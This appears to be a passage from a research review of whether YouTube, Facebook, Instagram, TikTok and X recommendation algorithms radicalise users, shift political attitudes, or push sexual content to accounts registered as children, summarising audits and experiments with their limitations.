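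*Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2020) instead used desktop browsing records that Nielsen, a market-research company, had collected from 309,813 American YouTube users between January 2016 and December 2019. Most of the data predate YouTube's change.

In sessions of at least 20 videos, the share of far-right videos barely changed from beginning to end, and was slightly higher near the start. Far-right videos were also no more common in longer sessions. Both results count against the rabbit-hole claim.

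The researchers then looked at the page people had visited immediately before each far-right video. It was an outside website in 41% of cases, another YouTube video in 36%, YouTube's homepage in 8%, a channel or user page in 7% and a search in 6%. YouTube also fills its homepage with recommendations, although the researchers treat it as an alternative to them, so the recommender could have played a part in up to 44% of these views. The figure may be higher, because the records can misclassify a video when someone has several browser tabs open. However, people reached left-leaning videos from another YouTube video slightly more often (40%), so this route was not unusually important for far-right videos.

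Unlike the comment study, the browsing records show movement in both directions. In an average month, 2% of people who mainly watched "anti-woke" channels (a category that includes much of the Intellectual Dark Web) switched to mainly watching far-right ones, while 6% of the far-right audience switched the other way. The anti-woke audience grew to be much larger than the far-right one, so the numbers of people moving each way may have been closer than these percentages suggest.

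Nielsen's records include the videos people watched but not the recommended videos they chose not to watch. Chen and colleagues recorded both with a browser extension that 1,181 Americans installed between July and December 2020. Using lists from other researchers and watchdog groups, they identified 322 "alternative" channels, such as Joe Rogan's and Steven Crowder's, and 290 extremist ones, such as that of former Ku Klux Klan leader David Duke.

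Recommendations to alternative or extremist channels very rarely appeared alongside other kinds of videos. But 48% of the recommendations alongside alternative videos led to more alternative videos, and 41% of those alongside extremist videos led to more extremist ones. To count rabbit holes, the researchers applied four conditions in turn, each narrowing down the remaining cases.

| Condition | Share of all video views | Share of participants |
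|---|---|---|
| The person followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist video | 0.17% | 7.3% |
| The video came from a more extreme type of channel than the one before | 0.07% | 5.4% |
| The person did not subscribe to that channel | 0.02% | 4.7% |
| The person did not subscribe to any channel of that type | 0.01% | 3.0% |

Only 1.0% of participants followed such a path to an extremist channel. But only 6% watched any extremist video, so about one in six of those viewers had reached at least one this way. That is roughly a dozen people in this sample, so the ratio is uncertain. The last condition is also strict, because it excludes people who had subscribed to similar channels after an earlier recommendation. Chen and colleagues therefore treat their figures as a lower bound.

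### A hundred thousand sock puppets

Sock puppets, automated accounts that imitate users, can follow recommendations further than most people would. In *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*, Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023) trained 100,000 of them. Each puppet watched 30 seconds of each of 100 videos from one of five political positions, ranging from very left to very right. The researchers then recorded the puppet's homepage and had it follow 20 "up next" recommendations in a row. They scored each video's slant from −1 (left) to +1 (right), based on the politics of the Twitter users who had shared it.

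The homepage closely reflected the training. The first video was very right 65.5% of the time for very-right puppets and very left 58.0% of the time for very-left puppets. Along the trail, the average score of the very-right videos that very-right puppets watched moved only from +0.77 to +0.79, and the average for very-left videos that very-left puppets watched moved from −0.75 to −0.79. These averages could not have moved far because they cover only videos that already counted as very right or very left. But the share of very-right videos grew by 37% over the trail for very-right puppets, while the share of very-left videos stayed roughly stable for very-left puppets.

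Haroon and colleagues also used lists of 4,150 channels that earlier researchers had labelled conspiratorial, radical or otherwise problematic. These channels supplied 1.2% of recommendations at the first step and 2.5% at the tenth, and 36.1% of puppets came across at least one. Such a small share can reach many viewers because each recommendation is another chance to see a problematic channel. If each recommendation has a 2% chance of being problematic, someone who receives 20 has about a one-in-three chance of seeing at least one.

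Problematic channels made up about 1.0% of recommendations to the puppets trained on centrist videos, compared with 1.4% for the very-right puppets. This is some of the best evidence that YouTube can recommend such channels to moderate viewers who have not looked for them. However, the lists of problematic channels include the Intellectual Dark Web as well as socialist and religious conservative channels, many of which would not count as extreme under this report's definition.

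### Separating the viewer from the recommender

To find out whether the recommender made someone's viewing more extreme, researchers need to compare what that person watched, using their browsing record, with where recommendations would have led the same person, using a puppet that follows them. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) devised a way to do this in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*.

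They selected the viewing histories of 125 real users from Nielsen data for October 2021 to December 2022. Of these, 93 came from a group that watched mostly far-right news and 32 from a centrist group. For each history, four automated accounts watched the same first 60 videos, so YouTube had the same information about all four. One account then watched the next 60 videos that the real user had watched. The other three chose their next 60 by fixed rules, taking the top video in the sidebar, a random one from the sidebar, or a random one from the homepage. The calculation is:

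user's preference = average partisanship of the real user's videos − average partisanship of the videos chosen by the rule

On the study's scale, 0 is neutral and scores above 0.16 count as far right. Suppose the real user's next 60 videos average 0.20, while the account that always takes the top recommendation averages 0.12. The difference of +0.08 means the user went further right than the recommendations would have led. A negative difference would mean the recommender was pushing people further right than they went by themselves.

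The differences were positive for all three rules. They were small for centrists and grew with the amount of far-right material in the first 60 videos. The researchers estimate that 30 additional far-right videos would widen the gap by about 0.06 to 0.09, roughly the distance from neutral to right-wing on their scale. The recommendations did not become steadily more partisan as the accounts continued.

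The method also helps explain why, in the earlier browsing study, people who watched several far-right videos in one session went on to watch more of them. Accounts with the same burst of viewing in their history received recommendations that were more moderate than what the real users watched next, so the burst was more likely a sign that the users' interests had changed than the cause of too many far-right recommendations.

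In a second experiment, accounts watched 30 or 120 videos from a far-right user's history and then switched to videos from a centrist's history. Far-right videos almost disappeared from the sidebar after 30 to 40 centrist videos, regardless of how many videos the account had watched before the switch. The homepage adjusted more slowly, and still showed a few far-right videos after 90 centrist videos.

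These results are strong evidence against a general pull toward the extremes on YouTube after 2019. But the baseline is each user's own viewing, and a recommender can be more moderate than a far-right viewer while still showing him many far-right videos. In the example, the videos played on the account averaging 0.12 are still mainly right-wing.

The real user may have found some of his later videos through recommendations, so they don't reflect only his own preferences. YouTube may also have influenced his tastes before he watched the first of the 60 videos. The experiment compressed months of viewing into two or three days, and Hosseinmardi and colleagues cannot rule out that a slower pace would have given different results.

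### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Data collected | Who chose the videos | Records recommendations? | Personalised to a viewing history? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, recommendation test | May–July 2019 | Simulated viewers clicking at random | Yes | No |
| Hosseinmardi and colleagues, browsing records | 2016–2019 | Real users | No | Yes |
| Chen and colleagues | July–December 2020 | Real users | Yes | Yes |
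| Haroon and colleagues | Before August 2022 | Puppets following recommendations | Yes | Yes, from 100 videos of one slant |
| Hosseinmardi and colleagues, counterfactual bots | Early 2023 | Real users' histories and fixed rules | Yes | Yes, from real histories |

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in who chose the videos. In the Nielsen browsing data, 80% of sessions consisted of a single video, so few people would reach the tenth step of a trail, where Haroon and colleagues found the most problematic channels. Problematic channels can therefore become more common along a trail of recommendations without becoming more common in ordinary sessions.

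Personalisation also explains some of the disagreement between studies. *Recommender systems and the amplification of extremist content* reports an experiment that accounted for personalisation on YouTube, Reddit and Gab. Only YouTube promoted extreme content after an account had interacted with far-right material. This fits Chen and colleagues' findings on the recommendations shown beside extremist videos. The studies broadly agree that YouTube offers more extreme videos to people who already watch them, but disagree mainly about what it recommends to other viewers.

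YouTube's 2019 change may also account for some of the difference. Chen and colleagues cite simulations from during and after 2019 in which problematic videos remained reachable but became less common in recommendations. The browsing records from 2016 to 2019 give little support to the idea that there was a rabbit hole for YouTube to close, but they cannot rule it out because they do not include what YouTube recommended.

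### Facebook's group recommendations

In a 2016 internal presentation, Facebook staff reported finding extremist content in more than a third of large German political groups. They said 64% of all joins to extremist groups were due to Facebook's recommendation tools, such as "Groups You Should Join". The Wall Street Journal reported on the presentation in May 2020.

A group recommendation can have a longer effect than a video recommendation, because someone who joins the group may receive its posts for months. The 64% figure does not measure how many of these people would have found the groups anyway, or what share of Facebook's group recommendations were for extremist groups.

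In 2019 a Facebook researcher created a test account for "Carol Smith", a fictional conservative mother in North Carolina who followed Fox News and Donald Trump. Within two days, Facebook recommended groups devoted to QAnon, a conspiracy theory about a secret ring of child abusers in power. NBC News reported the test in October 2021, using documents that Frances Haugen had disclosed. A single account cannot show how common this was, but this one started from mainstream conservative pages, so the result is consistent with the claim that recommendations lead users from mainstream to extreme content. In January 2021 Facebook said it would permanently stop recommending political groups.

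### Short videos and X

Recent audits have turned to short-video feeds, where users swipe to the next video and choose much less of what they watch. Most of these audits measure which party benefits, and a feed can favour one party without becoming more extreme.

Before Germany's February 2025 election, the campaign group Global Witness tested political recommendations using a few new accounts that followed the four largest parties and their leaders. The Insider, a news site, reports that 78% of TikTok's political recommendations featured content linked to the AfD, a far-right party. On X, 64% supported the AfD. Both shares were well above the party's share of the vote, which was about a fifth. However, the AfD was also unusually active on TikTok, and the test did not measure how much of the available political material was about the party. The results therefore show heavy exposure to AfD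 content, but not how much the ranking contributed to it.

Larger audits in the United States found smaller differences. Hazem Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) ran 323 experiments with automated TikTok accounts before the 2024 presidential election. Accounts that started with Republican videos received about 11.8% more recommendations matching their party than accounts that started with Democratic videos. Jinyi Ye and colleagues (2025) used 120 accounts to study X during the same campaign. New accounts had feeds that leaned right, while accounts with a political leaning saw more from their own side and less from the other.

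YouTube's short-video feed, Shorts, may lead people away from politics. Mert Can Cakmak and colleagues (2025) classified more than 680,000 Shorts and found that recommendations starting from videos on the South China Sea dispute or Taiwan's 2024 election moved toward entertainment. This is the opposite of what the rabbit-hole claim predicts, at least for those subjects.

Some tests are too small to support general conclusions. For example, a test that ran two accounts for three days could show what was recommended to those accounts, but not how often other users receive the same recommendations.

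Even careful audits go out of date. In *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025), Matej Mosnar and colleagues tried to reproduce earlier sock-puppet studies. They had to adjust the methods because TikTok and its videos had changed and problems in the original papers made some of the work hard to repeat. They found that results often held only for a short time, so the TikTok and X audits from the 2024 campaign are best read as evidence about those months.

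Repeating audits regularly and using matched accounts would help. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues, 2026), a study of advertising, paired a simulated minor with a simulated adult who had the same interests, gender and location, and ran both accounts over the same ten days. An audit of political content could use the same design with accounts that differ only in the political videos they watch at first, but it would need many more pairs than the three in that study.

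### Who sees extreme political videos

Most viewing of extremist and alternative channels on YouTube comes from a small, intensely interested audience. In Chen and colleagues' sample, 0.6% of participants accounted for 80% of the time spent on extremist channels, and 1.7% for 80% of the time spent on alternative ones. About 85% of views of extremist channels came from people who subscribed to at least one such channel.

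Many of these viewers had shown related attitudes earlier. In 2018, most participants had answered questions about hostility toward women. Chen and colleagues' model predicts that someone with the lowest hostility score would watch alternative channels for 0.4 minutes a week in 2020, and someone with the highest for 383 minutes. In the Nielsen browsing study by Hosseinmardi and colleagues, people who mainly watched far-right channels on YouTube were also about three times as likely as the average user to visit far-right news sites.

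This supports the view that most people who watch extreme political videos were already inclined to do so. It does not show where the inclination came from, since YouTube's recommendations before 2019 may have contributed to the attitudes people reported in 2018. *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics* (2026) argues for studying both what creators supply and what viewers demand, because platforms give both groups incentives.

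Even a small share of YouTube's audience is a large number of people. Hosseinmardi and colleagues estimate that about 335,000 Americans watched far-right videos on desktop computers in an average month between 2016 and 2019. Tech Policy Press' *Perhaps YouTube Fixed Its Algorithm. It Did Not Fix Its Extremism Problem* argues that YouTube still promotes extremist content and gives the people who make it a safe place to build a community, even if it no longer leads unsuspecting viewers to them. Consistent with this, Chen and colleagues found that two in five of the recommendations beside extremist videos led to another extremist video, so people who already watch such videos can easily find more.

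## Do algorithmic feeds change political attitudes?

Other researchers have given people different feeds and then asked them about their politics. Such experiments on Facebook, Instagram and an imitation of YouTube found little or no change in opinion, but two experiments on X did find small changes.

### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) worked with Meta to test chronological feeds during the 2020 US presidential election. About 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users took part between October and December, according to Princeton's School of Public and International Affairs (Princeton SPIA, 2023). A randomly chosen group saw the newest posts first, while the others kept the usual ranking.

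Iyer (2023) reports in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* that for people given chronological feeds on Facebook, posts from politically like-minded sources fell from 53.7% to 48.1% of what they saw, and posts from the other side fell from 20.7% to 18.7%. Uncivil content fell by almost half, but content from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two thirds. People with chronological feeds also spent much less time on both platforms.

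The two groups did not differ significantly in affective polarisation, policy polarisation, knowledge of the election or voter turnout.

Guess and colleagues, like Germano and colleagues, raise two doubts about this result. Three months may have been too short, and participants' friends still had ranked feeds, which influenced what those friends read and shared.

In a 2024 letter to *Science*, Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues argued that Meta had temporarily changed Facebook's ranking around the election to limit misinformation. If so, the study compared the chronological feed with a ranking that was designed to limit misinformation more than usual. That would make the chronological feed look worse on untrustworthy sources than it would have at other times, and it could hide harm done by the ordinary ranking. The comparison between the two groups is still valid for those three months, but it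 is weaker evidence about Facebook's algorithm in general.

Iyer quotes Michael Wagner, who evaluated the collaboration between Meta and the academics, as saying that Meta "set the agenda in ways that affected the overall independence of the researchers". Wagner nevertheless called the studies rigorous and carefully checked.

Other experiments in the same project each changed one feature of the Facebook feed. In one, reducing posts from like-minded sources by about a third for three months had no measurable effect on eight attitudes, including ideological extremity. In another, removing all reshared posts made no significant difference to polarisation. One likely reason is that politics and news make up only a small part of what most people see on Facebook, so even a large change in political posts leaves most of the feed unchanged.

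### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Participants in Meta's experiment had already been using ranked feeds, so it tested only the effect of removing them. On X in 2023, users could choose between a ranked and a chronological feed, so researchers could test the effects of switching the ranked feed on as well as off.

Gauthier and colleagues recruited 4,965 active American users of X through the polling company YouGov, without X's involvement. Before the experiment, 76% used the ranked feed, which was the default, and 24% used the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. About 85% said they had used their assigned feed always or most of the time.

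The assignment created four groups. The table gives their answers at the end, along with the accounts they followed.

| Outcome | Stayed on chronological | Switched to ranked | Stayed on ranked | Switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | 76.8% | 82.1% | 80.5% | 78.9% |
| Shared Republican policy priorities (average score) | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
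| Considered the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Did not view Ukraine's president positively | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Followed a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

Switching people from a chronological to an algorithmic feed moved their political views to the right. Their score for Republican priorities, such as inflation, immigration and crime, rose by 4.7 percentage points relative to people who stayed on the chronological feed. The share who rejected the Trump investigations rose by 5.5 points (the table's rounded figures differ slightly).

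Each of these estimates is uncertain. The plausible range for Republican priorities, for example, is 0.7 to 8.7 points. When Gauthier and colleagues combined all the questions on policy and current events, they found a shift of 0.12 standard deviations, with a range of 0.04 to 0.21. A shift of 0.12 would move someone from the middle of the sample to about the 55th percentile.

Switching the algorithm off had no significant effect on any outcome in the table. This comparison included 3,759 people, three times as many as the other comparison, so it would very probably have detected a shift of the same size in the opposite direction.

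Neither switch changed affective polarisation or party identification. The shift in opinion seems to have occurred mainly among Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views barely moved. Gauthier and colleagues are cautious about this difference because their sample is too small to compare subgroups reliably.

### Why switching off made no difference

Gauthier and colleagues' explanation is that the algorithm shows people accounts that they then follow, and these accounts stay in their feeds whether or not the algorithm is on.

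Each step has some support. A browser extension recorded the first 100 posts that some participants would have seen under each setting. Compared with the chronological feed, the ranked feed contained about 20% more conservative posts, 3% more liberal posts, 27% more posts from political activists and 58% fewer from news organisations. People who switched to the ranked feed became more likely to follow conservative accounts, especially those of activists. By the end, the share of posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feeds, which depend only on whom they follow, was 9 percentage points higher than for people who had stayed on the chronological setting. People who switched from the ranked feed to the chronological one did not significantly change the kinds of accounts they followed.

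The finding about which accounts people followed rests on a small sample. Only 556 people who started on the chronological feed shared their account names, so the 3.7-point increase in following conservative accounts amounts to about ten people.

The experiment also did not switch the algorithm on for seven weeks and then off again for the same people. Nature Asia's *X's algorithm may influence political attitudes* (2026), a press release about the study, states that the effects persist after users return to a chronological feed. Gauthier and colleagues inferred this from different people, who had used the ranked feed before the study began.

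The estimated effect of switching on the ranked feed comes from 1,206 people who had chosen the chronological feed. They were slightly older, better educated and more interested in news than users of the ranked feed. Adjusting for these differences did not change the results, but people who reject a default may differ in ways the survey missed, such as a stronger wish for control. They may also react more strongly to a ranked feed than other people do.

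The table gives the explanation some further support. After seven weeks, people who had switched to the ranked feed gave much the same political answers as people who had used it all along. Only the group that stayed on the chronological feed answered differently. This is the expected result if the algorithm had already changed its regular users, although regular users of the two feeds may have differed from the start.

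The shift to the right does not prove that the platform intended it. The experiment took place after Elon Musk bought the platform but about a year before he publicly endorsed Trump. Gauthier and colleagues cite earlier research finding that the algorithm already favoured right-wing content under the previous owners. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist in Rome, argues in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) that the algorithm promoted whatever was engaging, which in that setting was more conservative. With other users or in another country, the same ranking might push opinion to the left.

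### Moving hostile posts up and down

Switching a whole algorithm changes many things at once, including the share of entertainment, news and posts from strangers. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues instead changed the position of one kind of post. Their 2024 preprint, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, describes the method.

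The experiment ran in the summer of 2024 with 1,256 American users of X who identified as Democrats or Republicans. Participants installed a browser extension that intercepted their ranked feed and sent it to the researchers' server. A language model there checked each political post for eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party, opposition to cooperation between parties, and support for undemocratic practices or partisan violence. The system classed a post as hostile if it expressed at least four of the eight. About one post in ten did.

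After three days with no changes, the researchers altered the feeds for seven days. In one experiment, they pushed hostile posts so far down that participants saw 91% fewer of them than the control group did. In the other, they raised exposure by 23% by adding hostile posts from other participants' feeds that agreed with the participant's politics.

Participants rated their feelings toward the other party from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm) in short surveys in the feed and in a longer survey the day after the experiment.

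| Change in warmth toward the other party | Within the feed | The day after |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer hostile posts | +3.24 degrees | +2.11 degrees |
| More hostile posts | −2.56 degrees | −2.48 degrees |

All four changes are statistically significant, though the uncertainty ranges for the two later ones almost reach zero. Anger and sadness also fell or rose by about four or five points on a 100-point scale while people were using the feed, but these differences were no longer significant in the survey afterwards. Most participants (74%) said they had not noticed any effect on their experience of X, so they were probably not just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

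Piccardi and colleagues compare the changes in warmth over one week, two degrees on a scale of 100, to about three years of rising hostility between American parties. This comparison implies that average warmth has been falling by only about 0.7 degrees a year, and a two-degree change is small for any one person.

Nobody knows how long the change lasted, because the final survey came a day after the experiment. The participants were also unusually exposed to politics, because the researchers accepted only people whose feeds contained at least 5% political or social posts and recruited them during a presidential campaign.

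Piccardi and colleagues' experiment shows that hostile posts can make people feel colder toward the other party, but not that X's own ranking does so. A link is plausible because Milli and colleagues' audit found that hostility toward the other side was about a fifth more common in Twitter's ranked political tweets than in the chronological ones, which is close to the increase that had this effect in the experiment. However, Gauthier and colleagues found no change in affective polarisation when they switched the ranking on.

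Differences in timing may explain part of this. Feelings may change within days and return to normal over seven weeks, and they may be easier to change in an election summer. The studies also defined hostile posts differently, so the two increases may be less similar than they appear from the percentages.

### Slanted recommendations on an imitation of YouTube

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested the rabbit-hole claim in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, which reports four experiments with nearly 9,000 participants. They built a YouTube-like website with real YouTube videos and controlled its recommendations.

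*Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization* (Liu, Baum and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version covering three of the experiments, describes the procedure. Participants first answered questions about politics. A week later, they were assigned a video about gun control or the minimum wage, which they could watch or skip, and then chose the next from four recommendations. They could watch up to five videos before a second survey. For some participants, most recommendations took the same side as the video they had just watched, while for others, half took that side and half opposed it.

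The slanted recommendations changed which videos people chose and how long they stayed, but had little effect on their opinions. Because the researchers could make recommendations more slanted than YouTube's own, their result is also relevant to the claim that YouTube was more dangerous before its 2019 changes.

However, it tests that claim only over short periods. Participants spent an average of 23 minutes on the site, according to Penn's Computational Social Science Lab. A person who watches one side of an argument for an evening may react very differently from someone who does so every evening for two years. Gun control and the minimum wage are also familiar subjects on which many Americans have already made up their minds. Liu and colleagues say that their results do not rule out that YouTube radicalises people, because they did not study long-term exposure or especially susceptible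 people.

### How far the results conflict

The experiments disagree partly because they changed different things. On both Meta's platforms and X, taking the algorithm away from people who already used it had no detectable effect on their attitudes. Only Gauthier and colleagues tested what happens when people start using a ranked feed. Their result is compatible with the finding by Guess and colleagues, but it undermines using that finding to conclude that ranking has no political effect.

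Experiments in which people leave a platform fit this explanation. Gauthier and colleagues cite one from 2018 in which deactivating Facebook reduced political polarisation. Deactivation removes both the ranking and the accounts a person has come to follow, but it also removes everything else on Facebook and frees up the time people spent there, so the experiment cannot show which of these changes reduced polarisation.

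The platforms also differ. Many people go to X for politics, whereas political posts are a small part of most Facebook feeds. The kind of change an experiment makes to a feed may also matter more than the size of the change. A researcher quoted by Science Media Centre Spain argues that adjusting a feed's ideological mix often does little, while changing the amount of animosity in it has a measurable effect. Guess and colleagues' chronological feed seems to count against this view, since it cut uncivil content almost in half without reducing polarisation. However, incivility is broader than partisan hostility and includes quarrels that have nothing to do with politics.

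None of these experiments lasted much longer than three months, while many people have used ranked feeds for a decade. Multiplying a week's effect by the number of weeks does not give a realistic long-term estimate. At 2.48 degrees a week, warmth toward the other party would fall by 129 degrees in a year, on a 100-degree scale. The effects must level off or fade at some point, and the experiments cannot show when.

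An average can also hide large changes in a few people. If a feed lowered 1% of users' warmth toward the other party by 50 degrees and left everyone else unchanged, average warmth would fall by half a degree. Piccardi and colleagues' experiment would not have detected this, because its estimates have a margin of error of about two degrees in each direction. The small group that watches most of the extremist video on YouTube could be changing in this way without studies of ordinary users detecting it.

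### From a change of opinion to radicalisation

The changes in these experiments all fall short of radicalisation. Ranking immigration or inflation higher among the country's problems is an ordinary political view. Rejecting the Trump investigations was also common, since about a fifth of the people who stayed on X's chronological feed did so. Feeling two degrees colder toward the other party is far from supporting violence against it.

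A shift in ordinary opinion could be an early step toward extremism for some people, but most people who move to the right or left never become extremists. An effect on ordinary opinion therefore gives little indication of how many people would go on to become extremists.

There is very little experimental evidence on violence itself. The most relevant result available is from the Facebook experiment that removed reshared posts, for which Iyer reports no detectable effect on support for political violence. But the experiment measured that support through a survey and changed only one feature of the feed. It also took place during the election period, when Meta may have been using its emergency ranking. None of the experiments described here reports violent acts or membership of extremist organisations as an outcome.

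The nearest evidence on membership is Facebook's internal figure for how many extremist-group joins came from its recommendations, but joining a Facebook group takes only one click.

Political violence is so rare that a larger version of the same experiments would not show whether feeds increase it. If one person in 100,000 committed an act of political violence each year, a group of 23,000 people would commit about one act every four years on average. A feed that doubled this risk would be very serious for a country of 330 million people, but a three-month experiment would almost certainly record no violence in either group.

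## Sexual content in recommendations

People mostly watch sexual videos in private, and few would share, like or comment on them under their own names. A recommendation system therefore learns about their interest mainly from watch time and pauses, which do not distinguish desire from curiosity, surprise or embarrassment.

Sexual material can also reach people who have shown no interest in it. New accounts start with popular videos, some of which are sexual. Systems may also treat an innocent video like a sexual one if the same people watch both.

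Most tests use accounts registered as children's, because platforms promise to keep sexual material from children, whereas an adult may want it. When a child's account receives sexual videos, there are three possible explanations, and more than one can be true of the same case. The system may have drifted toward them by learning from the account's behaviour. Moderation, the platform's work of removing or age-restricting posts, may have failed. Or the system may be meeting demand from users who look for this material.

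### Accounts that lingered

In 2021 The Wall Street Journal set up 31 TikTok accounts registered to users aged 13 to 15 and studied their feeds for several months. Evans (2021) reports that TikTok showed these accounts thousands of videos about drugs, alcohol or sex, including more than a hundred that promoted pornography subscriptions and sex products. The longer an account spent on sexually explicit videos, the more of them TikTok showed it, according to International Business Times' *How TikTok’s Algorithm Traps Minors Into Sex, Drugs Video Loops*.

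TikTok objected that the test "in no way represents the behavior and viewing experience of a real person", Raw Story reported. The objection is partly fair, because a program that reliably stops at one subject gives a much clearer signal than a distracted teenager. But it does not explain why accounts registered as 13-year-olds could receive advertisements for pornography. The test is good evidence that TikTok's system learned from which videos the accounts lingered on, and it also suggests that moderation failed.

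The same signal works for other subjects. In a later Journal test, reported by To Vima, accounts registered as 13-year-olds paused on videos about the war in Israel and Gaza, and TikTok began to show them more, though they had not searched for anything or followed anyone. Amnesty International's *Dragged Into the Rabbit Hole* (2025) describes a similar pattern for depressive and suicidal videos in a test of three TikTok accounts in France. Suicidal content reached those accounts within three to four hours, which suggests that a system can learn from a child's distress much as it does from curiosity about sex.

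The Wall Street Journal worked with Laura Edelson, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, on *Instagram Recommends Sexual Videos to Accounts for 13-Year-Olds, Tests Show* (2024), which covers seven months of tests ending in June. Instagram's owner, Meta, had said in January 2024 that it was restricting sexually suggestive material for teenagers.

Reels, Instagram's short-video feed, first showed the new accounts comedy, cars, stunts and people getting hurt, according to PetaPixel's *Instagram Recommends Sexual Videos to Users as Young as 13, Study Finds* (2024). Testers scrolled past these and soon received sexual videos. When they watched "moderately racy" videos in full and skipped the rest, Instagram recommended more explicit ones, according to The Daily Beast's *Instagram Pushes Sexual Content to Accounts for 13-Year-Olds*. Videos from people who sell sexual content appeared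 after about three minutes. Within 20 minutes, such posts filled the feed, Quartz reported.

The Instagram result is closer to drift than the TikTok result, because the videos became more explicit as the accounts watched. However, Instagram showed the accounts mildly sexual videos before they had watched any, so learning from their viewing cannot explain how the sequence began. Engadget's *Instagram is reportedly recommending sexual Reels to teens as young as 13* describes such videos as present from the start. They were probably part of what Instagram showed new users, perhaps because other people watched them.

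Meta called the test artificial and said it did not match how teenagers use Instagram. The Journal ran the same test on Snapchat and TikTok, and neither recommended similar videos to the accounts. A short-video feed can therefore learn from watch time without recommending such videos, at least to accounts registered as children.

### What new accounts see first

In a test of TikTok published on 3 October 2025, the campaign group Global Witness ruled out an account's own history as an explanation for its recommendations. The group created seven accounts in the United Kingdom, all registered as 13-year-olds, on factory-reset phones with no search history. The accounts used "restricted mode", which TikTok says limits sexually suggestive content.

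*TikTok searches pushed 13-year-olds toward pornographic content, report says* (Nicolaci da Costa, 2025) states that TikTok suggested sexualised searches to three of the seven accounts the first time the user clicked into the search bar, and that all seven reached pornography within a few clicks. One account reached it in two clicks, one on the search bar and one on a suggested search, according to The Christian Institute's *TikTok blasted for suggesting hardcore porn to 13-year-olds*.

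News reports differ on the number of test accounts, probably because Global Witness ran the test twice. Its researchers noticed the problem in April during other work and told TikTok, which said it had taken immediate action. According to the BBC's *TikTok recommends porn to children, says report*, they then set up four accounts in late July and early August and found sexual suggestions again. If the total of seven includes those four, the other three came from the earlier round.

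After the second round, TikTok said it had investigated, removed videos that broke its rules and improved its search suggestions. It also said it removes nine in ten such videos before anyone views them. The pornographic videos in the test were hard to catch because their makers had embedded them in innocent footage to get past moderation. But this does not explain the suggested searches, many of which were openly sexual.

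The test covered search suggestions, so its results do not show what would have appeared in the main feed. Users still had to click on a suggestion, but they did not have to think of the search or type it. Global Witness concluded that TikTok's "search algorithms actively push minors towards pornographic content". The results establish exposure but not amplification, because the test had no baseline, such as new accounts registered as adults.

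Because the accounts were new, TikTok could not have learned a sexual interest from them. Other TikTok users were also puzzled and posted comments asking what was wrong with their suggestions. The suggestions may have come from what other people searched for, in which case they reflected existing demand and moderation failed to keep them from children. But suggestions can also produce the searches that appear to justify them. If the app shows a sexual phrase to 10,000 people and 3% click out of curiosity, it records 300 searches that nobody had planned to make. A system that learns from search counts may then suggest the phrase to more people.

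About six months after Britain's new child-safety rules took effect, the British radio station LBC tested TikTok's feed with two accounts. One posed as a 13-year-old boy interested in football and viewed only what the app recommended, without searching. Hand reports in *Self-harm, eating disorders, golly dolls and Bernard Manning* that this account received numerous sexual videos. A single account, with no count of sexual videos per hundred shown, is little evidence of how common such recommendations are.

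On 16 July 2026, Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation into the wider question of whether TikTok meets its legal duties to protect children from harmful content. Opening an investigation does not mean Ofcom has found a breach.

### Innocent videos with a sexual audience

Suppose a family posts a video of its children at a birthday party, and 20 relatives and friends watch it. Then 180 strangers who often watch sexual videos watch it too. Those strangers now provide 90% of the evidence about who likes the video. A system that places videos close to the people who watch them will move the birthday video toward sexual ones, even though the video itself hasn't changed.

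The system may then offer the family's video to more people who watch sexual content. In June 2019 the New York Times reported that YouTube had been doing this with home videos of children. Researchers at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center came across the pattern while studying YouTube in Brazil. They started from sexual videos of adults and had a program follow the recommendations thousands of times. YouTube recommended videos of younger and younger women, and eventually ordinary videos of children. One Brazilian family's video had drawn about 400,000 views.

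Moderators checking these home videos one at a time would have found nothing to remove. Some viewers wanted such videos, but the families had not posted them for that audience. The recommender showed them to those viewers, many of whom might never have found them by searching. YouTube said it would limit recommendations of videos that it thought put children at risk, but it would not stop recommending videos of children altogether, because many creators depend on recommendations for views.

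The program's trail does not show how many viewers followed it, or whether the recommendations created or strengthened a sexual interest in children in any of them.

The link also works in the opposite direction, from children's accounts to sexual material. In 2023 The Wall Street Journal created Instagram accounts that followed only young gymnasts, cheerleaders and other teenage or younger influencers. Instagram showed these accounts sexualised footage of children and openly sexual videos of adults, alongside advertisements for companies such as Disney, according to The Christian Post's *Instagram Reels exposing kids to ‘overtly sexual content’ next to Disney ads*. The Journal had noticed that many of the young influencers' followers were adult men, and that many of the followers had also shown interest in sexual content, according to Movieguide's *Instagram Pushing ‘Sexual’ Content To Young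 Users, New Report Finds*.

Both retellings describe the recipients as young users, but the Journal's headline referred to adults who follow children. The test is therefore poor evidence of what children see on Instagram. It is better evidence that Instagram recommends what similar users like, since the test accounts had followed nobody but children and were shown what those children's other followers liked. This explanation is likely but unproven, because Instagram may also have used other clues, such as the subject of the videos.

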